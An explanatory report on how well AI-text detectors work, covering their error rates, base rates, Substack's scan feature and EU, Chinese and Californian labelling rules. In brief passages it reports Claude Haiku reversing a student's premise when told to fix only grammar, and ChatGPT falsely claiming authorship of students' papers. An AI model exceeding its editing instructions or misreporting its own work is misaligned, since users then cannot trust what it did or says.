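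Independent results on RAID, a public collection of texts mostly by models from around 2023, are also less impressive. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 missed 0.93% of the machine texts in a random sample of it. Visokay and colleagues' published counts imply that the newer Pangram 4 missed about 13% of the 2,891 machine texts in their own RAID sample. The two samples may have differed in their mix of generators or text lengths, but neither team explains the gap. Masrour and colleagues warn that a public test collection is a poor guide to current performance after its release, because developers can easily train on it.

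### Other languages

Detectors are much weaker outside English. Visokay and colleagues compared five of them on machine text in eight other languages. They set the four open detectors to flag about 1% of human text and used the commercial Pangram 4's own verdicts. Pangram 4 caught 71% of the machine texts, about twice as many as its open version. Binoculars caught about 15%, and an open classifier built on RoBERTa caught 0.5%.

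Hans and colleagues had already noticed this weakness in Binoculars, and suspected that the two Falcon models it uses were the cause. These models write poorly in languages that were rare in their training text, so they are bad at predicting what a better model would write. When Visokay and colleagues used two Qwen models instead, sensitivity outside English rose to 0.276, but AUROC in English was only 0.702.

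All the non-English machine text in this test came from models of around 2023, and none of it was in French, Spanish or Japanese. The figures could be quite different for a current model writing in one of those languages.

The team also found that each detector's error rate varied with page length. On English pages from before 2022, Binoculars wrongly flagged 6.9% of those with 500 to 900 characters but only 1.3% of those with 1,800 or more, where it had more words to average over. The open version of Pangram wrongly flagged more of the long pages (5.9%) than the short ones (3.7%).

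The two methods are so different that they rarely make the same mistake. Of 1.77 million old pages that were wholly or partly in English, only 0.3% were flagged by both detectors, almost exactly the share expected by chance. A cautious user could therefore act only when both agree, but would miss many more machine texts. On RAID, both detectors flagged only 58% of the machine texts, compared with about 72% for either one alone.

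### Tests on edited and mixed text

Whether a detector is right to flag edited text depends on what the user wants to find. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test on abstracts, the summaries at the start of research papers. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015. After a language model lightly edited these abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. For edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%.

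The paper treats these flags as a risk of false positives because a person wrote the original abstract, but they would be correct in a survey that counts AI-edited pages. Pangram missed less than 3% of the new abstracts that a model wrote from the article alone.

The same difficulty affects tests in other languages. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that Originality.ai was 96% accurate on Arabic articles, but that its performance fell by 69% on articles that GPT-4o had polished, some of them only slightly.

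Detectors with a "mixed" label let users decide how strict to be, but that label is less reliable than an "AI" verdict. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays that predate ChatGPT and so could not contain its text. Both tools very rarely labelled these essays "AI". Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" verdicts also counted as AI. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed verdicts and also accepted less confident ones. Someone who treats every "mixed" result as evidence of AI use will therefore falsely accuse many more people than the advertised error rates suggest.

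Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on co-written essays and scientific texts for which they knew what share of the words a model had written. The Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of the documents with a share under 25%. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of those with a share over 75%. It may have missed so many because even a few human sentences could be enough to raise a text's average surprise.

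Detectors with near-perfect scores on test collections can also disagree about published writing. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. The two tools gave the same label to 88.2% of them. GPTZero labelled 108 of Pangram's 500 AI articles human, but only 10 of the other 500 AI. Nobody knows how reporters wrote these articles, so the comparison cannot show which tool was right.

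### Whether detection must eventually fail

If language models learned to write exactly as people do, no detector could work from the text alone. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues formalised this idea in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). Their limit on detection depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, across all possible yes-or-no tests of a text, between the share of machine texts that pass and the share of human texts that pass. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are identical in distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

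By this definition, a detector's sensitivity can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Adding up the best possible sensitivity over every false positive rate from 0 to 1 gives the limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.2, even the best possible detector would give the machine text the higher score in at most 68% of random pairs of one human and one machine text (0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68). If it flagged 1% of human texts, it could catch at most 21% of machine texts.

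The limit sets the highest AUROC a detector can reach for a given TV, so a measured AUROC also gives a minimum for TV. An AUROC of 0.99, for example, is possible only if TV is at least 0.86. In the main tests by Jabarian and Imas, which grouped passages by type and not by length, Pangram's lowest AUROC was 0.9979, for restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash. That puts TV for those texts at about 0.94 or more. Among passages of under 50 words, its lowest AUROC was 0.963, for news by Claude Opus 4, which requires a TV of at least about 0.73. As Hans and colleagues argue, the success of detectors is evidence that language models imitate human writers imperfectly.

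Better models will not necessarily bring TV closer to zero. Companies train chatbots to give helpful, well-organised answers, which is a different goal from writing like a typical person. A model could become much more capable and still keep a recognisable style. Epoch AI's results with 2026 models are consistent with this.

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues accept the formula for the limit but point out that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing grows with the amount of text. As long as the two differ at all, a detector with enough samples can tell them apart.

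Suppose a certain sentence rhythm appears in 40% of human sentences and 60% of machine sentences. For one sentence, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2, so detection is poor. In 100 independent sentences, a human writer would use the rhythm about 40 times and a machine about 60. A detector that flags any text with more than 50 uses would catch about 97% of machine texts and wrongly flag about 2% of human ones.

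This fits the tests in which detectors did better on long passages than on short ones. But sentences in a real article are not independent, because they share a subject and an author, so each new sentence adds less information than in the example. The argument also applies to collections of short texts. A forum moderator who can't tell whether a single 20-word comment is machine-written might be able to tell from 100 comments by the same account, if one author wrote them all.

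## What happens when detectors and labels become common

Readers, editors and lawmakers have begun to rely on detectors and labels, but nobody has yet shown that this reduces machine text or misinformation. Most of a detector's flags are right where machine text is common, but false flags can outnumber correct ones where it is rare. Even a correct flag shows only where the wording came from, so readers still have to find out whether the claims are true.

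### Substack's scan button

On 21 July 2026, the newsletter platform Substack gave its readers a button that runs the AI detector Pangram on other people's writing. It works on posts, notes, replies and comments of more than 100 words, and estimates how much a person wrote and how much involved AI. It doesn't cover anything from before the launch, which was at 4.30 pm that day according to *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature* (McPhee, 2026). Only the reader who asks for a scan sees the result. A spokesperson told the news site 404 Media that the scans do not affect which writing Substack helps readers discover (*Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*).

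Writers can scan their own drafts before publishing, and can report and remove a scan that they believe is mistaken. They can also switch off scanning for a particular post, in which case readers see "AI detection unavailable". Substack at first required writers to scan a post before switching scanning off, but dropped that step within days because of complaints. Writers can also add a "How I make this" statement, which appears whenever someone scans their work.

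In *Against Claudefishing*, Substack's chief executive, Chris Best (2026), objects to readers giving their attention to something with no human thought behind it while believing that a person wrote it. He calls this "Claudefishing", after "catfishing", which means deceiving people online with a false identity. He says his complaint is not about AI or bad writing. Best argues that undisclosed machine text makes human writers harder to find. He also fears that readers who have to wonder whether a text is real will lose trust in all writers, including those who use AI thoughtfully, and that this will threaten writers' incomes. He accepts that Pangram makes mistakes and can't detect how much care went into a text or whether the writer used AI for research.

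Best wants readers to know whether a person is addressing them, and his company has a commercial interest in that. Racket News, itself a Substack newsletter, points out that the business has always depended on the appeal of human voices. None of these reasons is about accuracy, so the button could do everything Best hopes for without making Substack's newsletters any more truthful.

Little is known about how people have used it since. In the first week, Substack wrote that many publishers were trying the tools, but gave no numbers for scans, disputes or removals. A survey from shortly before the launch provides a baseline for later comparison. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, Pangram scanned just over a million social media posts and flagged 21.9% of those on Substack as AI-generated or AI-assisted, the lowest share of any platform it examined. On LinkedIn it flagged more than 40%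 of longer posts. Repeating the survey could show whether Substack's share has fallen, but not whether writers had stopped using AI or learned to hide it.

### What writers object to

Tech Trenches objects that the button leaves most of the work to writers. A reader presses it once, while a writer has to draft a statement, check every text and contest mistakes. Nobody at Substack reviews a score before the reader sees it. The newsletter also blames the company's advice to writers. Substack had told them that those who posted three or more thoughtful notes in their launch week gained 50% more subscribers, and pressure to post frequently can give people a reason to let a model write. Tech Trenches admits that it cannot prove the advice had this effect.

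Other objections come from people who use AI openly. Mack Collier, who writes a small newsletter, told his readers that he would not apologise for using AI, because it makes his posts better organised. Monica Hebert, who is seventy, wrote that a detector cannot show who had the original thought, rejected the first version or rewrote the ending. She can explain this in a statement to people who scan her work, but they will read it alongside a score that may already have convinced them.

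If most writers with good scores leave the scan on, readers will start to assume that anyone who switches it off has a bad score. Writers who switch it off on principle will then look as if they are hiding one.

One of those principles is privacy. In *Why I won't be using Pangram AI scoring*, Smiley objects that every scan gives a writer's text to another company, which could use it to improve its product. Substack says that neither it nor Pangram uses the writing to train generative AI models. That does not fully answer her objection, because it does not cover training a detector, which is not a generative model.

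Several critics think writers will adapt to detectors. The software developer Perry Metzger argues that anyone with access to a detector can train a model to evade it. Mor Naaman, who worked on the experiments with AI-written dating and rental profiles, calls detection a losing battle because writers will scan their work too and revise it until it passes (The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’*). Karo (2026), in *Does Pangram Work on Substack?*, reports that after a month some writers were advising one another to add typos to look human. Karo says the trick doesn't work, in which case the typos only make the prose worse.

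### Automatic labels and editors' checks

Pangram also offers a Chrome extension. According to AI Directory, it labels likely machine-generated text on Reddit, X, LinkedIn, Medium and Substack as the user scrolls, so readers no longer have to request a scan. A writer who switches off Substack's button cannot stop readers from using the extension or pasting the text into Pangram's website.

Editors use the same tools to decide what to publish. World History Encyclopedia does not accept AI-generated or AI-assisted articles, and screens submissions with Pangram (World History Encyclopedia's *Behind the Scenes*). Columbia Journalism Review reports that Pangram also works with PubShield, which checks manuscripts for AI use and plagiarism, and with Tremau, a content moderation company. Enforcing a rule as strict as the encyclopedia's depends on how the detector classifies lightly edited text, for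 which results differ most between detectors.

A false flag can harm a writer more when an editor sees it than when a reader does, because the editor may reject the article and remember the writer's name, while the reader may skip only one post. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, describes writers who say that editors' tools wrongly flagged their work, and who are left guessing what triggered the result.

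### How many flags are right

A detector's error rates do not by themselves tell a reader how far to trust a flag. That also depends on the base rate, which here is the prevalence of machine text in the collection being scanned:

share of flags that are right = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

Suppose a detector with 95% sensitivity scans a million texts. If 24% of them are machine-written, roughly the share that Visokay and colleagues estimated for longer web pages, the detector catches 228,000 of the 240,000 machine texts. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, it also flags 3,800 of the 760,000 human texts. The table shows how these counts change with other values.

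| Prevalence | False positive rate | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.5% | 228,000 | 3,800 | 98% |
| 24% | 4% | 228,000 | 30,400 | 88% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 1% | 4% | 9,500 | 39,600 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 9,500 | 99 | 99% |

All these values are realistic for some tool or collection. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of short Amazon reviews in Jabarian and Imas's test, and Originality.ai wrongly flagged almost 4% of the older human passages in Epoch AI's test. Pew researchers found a prevalence of about 1% on university and government websites. The last row uses the false positive rate of one in 10,000 that Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, gave 404 Media. If his estimate holds for the texts in question, even a flag on a government website is nearly always right.

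Readers can therefore have good reason to believe a flag on a site full of marketing posts but doubt one from the same tool in a newspaper that rarely uses AI. Flags could be more reliable if readers scanned only texts they already suspected. If half of the texts they scanned were machine-written, 96% of flags would be right even with a false positive rate of 4%. But ordinary readers recognise machine text little better than chance, so it may be hardly more common among the texts they suspect than among the rest.

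Evasion also makes flags less reliable. Suppose people who publish machine text rework half of it until it passes, while human writers leave their own work unchanged. At a prevalence of 1% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, the share of correct flags then falls from 66% to 49%, because the detector catches half as many machine texts but wrongly flags just as many human ones. Substack's draft scans let honest writers find false flags before readers do, but they also let dishonest writers check whether their reworked text passes.

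Someone who publishes 150 texts a year without AI would have a 53% chance of being flagged at least once that year if detectors wrongly flag 0.5% of human-written texts, and a 1.5% chance if they wrongly flag one in 10,000. These figures assume that errors are random, but in practice errors tend to fall on particular kinds of writing, so a few writers may be flagged repeatedly and most never.

### Disputed results

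The essayist Freddie deBoer, whom Best quotes in his announcement, had published a critical test of Pangram two days earlier. Tech Trenches reports that he scanned a section of about 300 words from an old essay, and Pangram rated it entirely machine-written. It rated the full 5,000-word essay entirely human, and marked both results as high-confidence. DeBoer then deliberately wrote a passage that Pangram mistook for machine text, which took him about fifteen minutes. He still considers Pangram useful and has not told anyone to stop using it.

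Spero replied that any classifier can be tricked, and that deliberate tricks don't show how often it misjudges ordinary writing. That answers the second test but not the first, because the old section was ordinary writing. He also explained that version 3.3 judges each segment of roughly 150 to 350 words as a whole, so a 200-word segment with 50 words from a model may count as AI throughout, which he called "not ideal".

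If a detector's score is the percentage of segments it flags, the score can be misleading. Suppose a 1,000-word essay contains 250 machine-written words and is divided into five equal segments. If each segment contains 50 of those words, the score could be 100%. If one segment contains 200 of them and another contains the remaining 50, the score could be 40%. A reader would probably take either number as the share of words that a model wrote, which is 25% in both cases.

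Very short texts are even riskier. Karo gave Pangram two transcripts of remarks from meetings, 65 and 52 words long, and it labelled both fully AI-generated. These are only two examples from one speaker, but they support Substack's decision to refuse anything under 100 words.

Careless use of detection tools can do more damage than the tools' own errors. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' papers, and threatened to fail them when it said yes. ChatGPT could not reliably identify its own writing. At least one student was reportedly cleared after producing time-stamped drafts from Google Docs.

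Reports about detectors can be careless too. In 2023 Turnitin, a detector common in universities, claimed a false positive rate of under 1%. SAN's *Substack’s new AI-detection tool has some critics worried about false flags* contrasts that claim with a false positive rate of more than 50% in a *Washington Post* test. But the newspaper tested only 16 samples, some of them wholly or partly machine-written, and counted every kind of mistake. Its result gave reason to doubt Turnitin's accuracy but was not a false positive rate.

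People also make false accusations without any software. Tech Trenches describes a client who rejected every generated text as slop. When the team sent the client one of the client's own articles, which its staff had written before such tools existed, the client called that slop too. An accurate detector could have provided evidence that a person wrote the article. Detectors should therefore be compared with the suspicions people would otherwise act on, not with a world without accusations.

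### Writers working in a second language

The best-known evidence of unfairness is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, a 2023 paper by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the foreign students' essays but almost none of the American ones. Eighteen of the 91 were wrongly flagged by all seven detectors.

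The likely reason is that many detectors at the time relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. People with a limited vocabulary use common words and simple constructions, which are easy to predict. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the foreign students' essays, the average false positive rate fell to about 12%.

The two groups of essays also differed in the writers' ages and in the task, so language may not explain the whole gap. The detectors are also out of date. OpenAI withdrew its detector, one of the seven, in July 2023 because of low accuracy.

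Newer tools seem to do much better, at least on long texts. According to Tech Trenches, researchers at Vrije Universiteit Brussel tested Pangram in June 2026 on 40 academic papers by people writing in English as a second language, and it flagged none. Each paper had at least 4,000 words. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 7% of such papers, a test of 40 would produce no errors about one time in twenty. Tech Trenches found no similar test on posts of around 150 words, which Substack's readers can now scan.

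People are also biased. In an experiment by Haoran Chu and colleagues, which Tech Trenches also describes, 644 Americans read fictional college applications and judged whether the applicants had used AI. They suspected international students more often, especially when the writing had features that sound machine-made. When they suspected AI, they rated the applicant as less competent, less sociable and less moral. A detector that treated second-language writers fairly could protect them from this bias, but one with the same faults as the detectors of 2023 would seem to confirm it.

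Second-language writers also have good reasons to use AI for editing, and a detector may correctly flag the result. Tech Trenches is written by someone whose third language is English and who has used Grammarly since 2021 to fix grammar and sentence structure. This counted as editing in 2021 but can now be labeled "AI-assisted". The label is technically correct, but a reader who takes it to mean that a machine did the thinking will misjudge the writer.

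### Origin and truth

A detector estimates where a text's wording came from, but a reader worried about misinformation wants to know whether its claims are right. In statements Substack collected, one writer reports producing every first draft alone but using AI to gather background material and help with data analysis. Another has AI turn their thinking into clear, professional English but says it never supplies the substance. A detector would probably pass the first writer's text and flag the second's, although AI had more opportunity to introduce false claims into the first.

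Detectors will not flag a hallucinated statistic that someone copies into their own sentence, or any lie or mistake that a person writes without help.

Even a perfect detector would be a poor filter for falsehoods. In the earlier example of a million texts, 24% are machine-written. If 10% of the machine texts and 5% of the human ones made a false central claim, there would be 24,000 false machine texts and 38,000 false human ones. A reader who rejected every flagged text would discard 216,000 accurate texts and still be exposed to 61% of the false ones. Nobody knows the real rates of false claims, but the test by Dolezal and colleagues was too small to rule out a gap of this size between machine and human texts.

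Knowing a text's origin can still help readers decide how much checking to do, even if it doesn't settle whether the text is true. In this example, a fact-checker with time for 1,000 texts would expect to find 100 false ones by checking flagged texts, but 50 by checking unflagged ones. Readers can also use a flag to decide what to check first, such as whether the cited works exist.

This is a sound argument for scanning an unfamiliar website before relying on its medical advice. Its strength depends on how much more often machine texts are false than human ones in the same setting, which the research has not established. It also works only if readers do the extra checking. A reader who treats "human" as a mark of reliability would check less, even on pages that people wrote to deceive.

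### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and sets two duties for text. Companies that supply text generators must add software-readable marks to the generated text and provide a tool for detecting those marks. People and organisations that use AI professionally must visibly disclose that text was generated or altered by AI if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or science.

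The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave providers of generators already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add the marks. It did not delay the requirement for visible labels. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower.

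In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to comply. It sets out several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Lara Translate's *EU AI Act Article 50 and AI Translation* lists these as signed and time-stamped metadata where the format allows it, an invisible watermark, and special rules for very short text. Text is harder to mark than a photograph because a paragraph copied out of a chatbot loses the file's metadata. Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, but signing creates no legal presumption that they comply.

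The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt spelling and grammar correction, minor polishing and translation from the duty to mark text. The law firm Covington notes that the draft version had required marks on translations. Summaries still need a mark, as does rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning beyond minor correction. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

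Whether a text needs a mark thus depends more on who supplied its claims than on who supplied its words. Software chooses every word of a machine translation, but the translation needs no mark because its meaning should stay the same. The critics of the spell-checker comparison hold broadly the same view.

The line between editing and writing is hard to apply automatically. The same chatbot may correct a comma for one user and write an article for the next, and only the correction is exempt. A company can't tell from the request alone whether a result is exempt. When Abdulhai and colleagues told Claude Haiku to fix only the grammar in a student's text, it reversed the student's premise. A company must therefore either judge each result or mark more text than the law requires.

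**Human review.** Publishers do not have to label an AI-written article if a person has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Under the European Commission's standard, the reviewer must know the subject and examine the article's substance, including at least checking the facts. A spell check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system is not enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher should make it easy to find out who is responsible.

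Under this rule, a newspaper can publish an AI-written summary of a council decision without a label if an editor has properly checked it. A website that posts unreviewed AI-generated articles about EU policy must label them, and so must someone who sells an unreviewed AI-written book on climate change.

A label comes closer than a detector to what a worried reader wants to know, because it should mean that nobody properly checked the text. But the label mentions only AI, and Altay and Gilardi's experiments suggest that readers will take it to mean that AI did everything. A missing label could mean that an editor checked the article, that a person wrote it without checking anything, or that the publisher is breaking the law.

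The duty to label also doesn't cover novels, private messages, most advertising, a chatbot's answer to the person who asked, or people who use AI for personal purposes. Platforms that only carry other people's text don't have to label it under the Act, though the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks. A hobbyist can therefore post generated health advice without a visible label. The text should still carry the generator's mark, but few readers will run a tool to look for it.

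### China and California

China requires more labelling than the EU. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, cover text as well as images, audio and video. They require visible labels in many uses and hidden labels in a file's metadata. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then explain the user's duty to label it and must keep a record for at least six months.

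Chinese platforms must also check what people post. If they find the hidden label, they tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If they find no label but the user declares AI use, they label the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but the platform finds other traces of generation, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated. That last rule can turn an uncertain detector result into a public notice, and many of these notices can be wrong when machine-written posts are rare. If 1% of a platform's posts are machine-written and its detector has a false positive rate of 4%, four out of five notices would be on human writing.

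California's approach is narrower. Its AI Transparency Act requires the makers of large generative systems to offer a free detection tool and include hidden disclosures in their output, but only for images, video and audio. A 2025 amendment set the act's starting date at 2 August 2026, the same day as Europe's rules. Another Californian law, in force since 2019, covers text. It prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

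All these rules depend heavily on the willingness of publishers and companies to obey the law. A propagandist can leave out the label, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the watermark.

### Proving that a person wrote something

Readers could look for evidence that a person wrote a text, rather than for signs that a machine did. The simplest evidence is a declaration by the writer. *Is Substack's New AI-Detection Tool Good or Bad for Writers?* presents a "NO-AI" logo that its author displays and has released for anyone to use, including dishonest writers. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has offered a registered "Human Authored" mark for books since 2025. This mark also depends on the author's word, but an author who lies breaks an agreement with the Guild and risks public embarrassment.

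Writing software can supply stronger evidence by recording how a text was produced. Google Docs keeps earlier versions of a document, and Grammarly offers a report on which parts a user typed, pasted or generated. Other tools record every keystroke, so a reader can replay the writing.

| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A detector's flag | The wording resembles machine text | Some human writing does too |
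| A watermark | A particular company's model produced the wording | Most rewriting weakens it, and some models have none |
| A disclosure label | The publisher admits to using AI | Dishonest publishers leave it out |
| A writer's statement or logo | The writer claims to have worked in a certain way | Anyone can make the claim |
| A record of the writing | Someone typed and revised the text over time | A person can copy out generated text by hand |

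Someone typing 40 words a minute would need about 48 minutes to copy the 1,900 words that a model can produce in one minute. That would slow down a person who wanted to publish thousands of articles, but it would hardly deter a student with one essay to hand in. A program that imitates human typing, with pauses and corrections, could remove this obstacle unless the recording software detects that no person is at the keyboard.

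Verifying that each account belongs to a real person, as Zelikman imagined in 2019, could stop one operator from posing as five hundred citizens, but a verified person could still paste in a generated comment.

Records also have drawbacks for honest writers. A full replay exposes discarded sentences and private remarks, which some people would find harder to share than the finished text. If editors began to demand records, anyone who writes by hand or in simple software would come under suspicion for having none.

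Drafts are easier to justify as a defence against a false accusation. A writer can choose to show them, as the student in Texas did, and an editor can ask how the argument developed. Tech Trenches describes a 2026 preprint by Nathan Garland that recommends universities never treat a detector's score as the only evidence of misconduct. A teacher can compare the essay with a student's earlier work, whereas a Substack reader who scans a stranger's post usually has only the score.

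Drafts don't prove that a text is accurate, since people also write falsehoods. Notes of where each figure and quotation came from are more useful for judging accuracy. They are some evidence that the writer did the research, and they let readers check the claims whether a person or a machine wrote the text.
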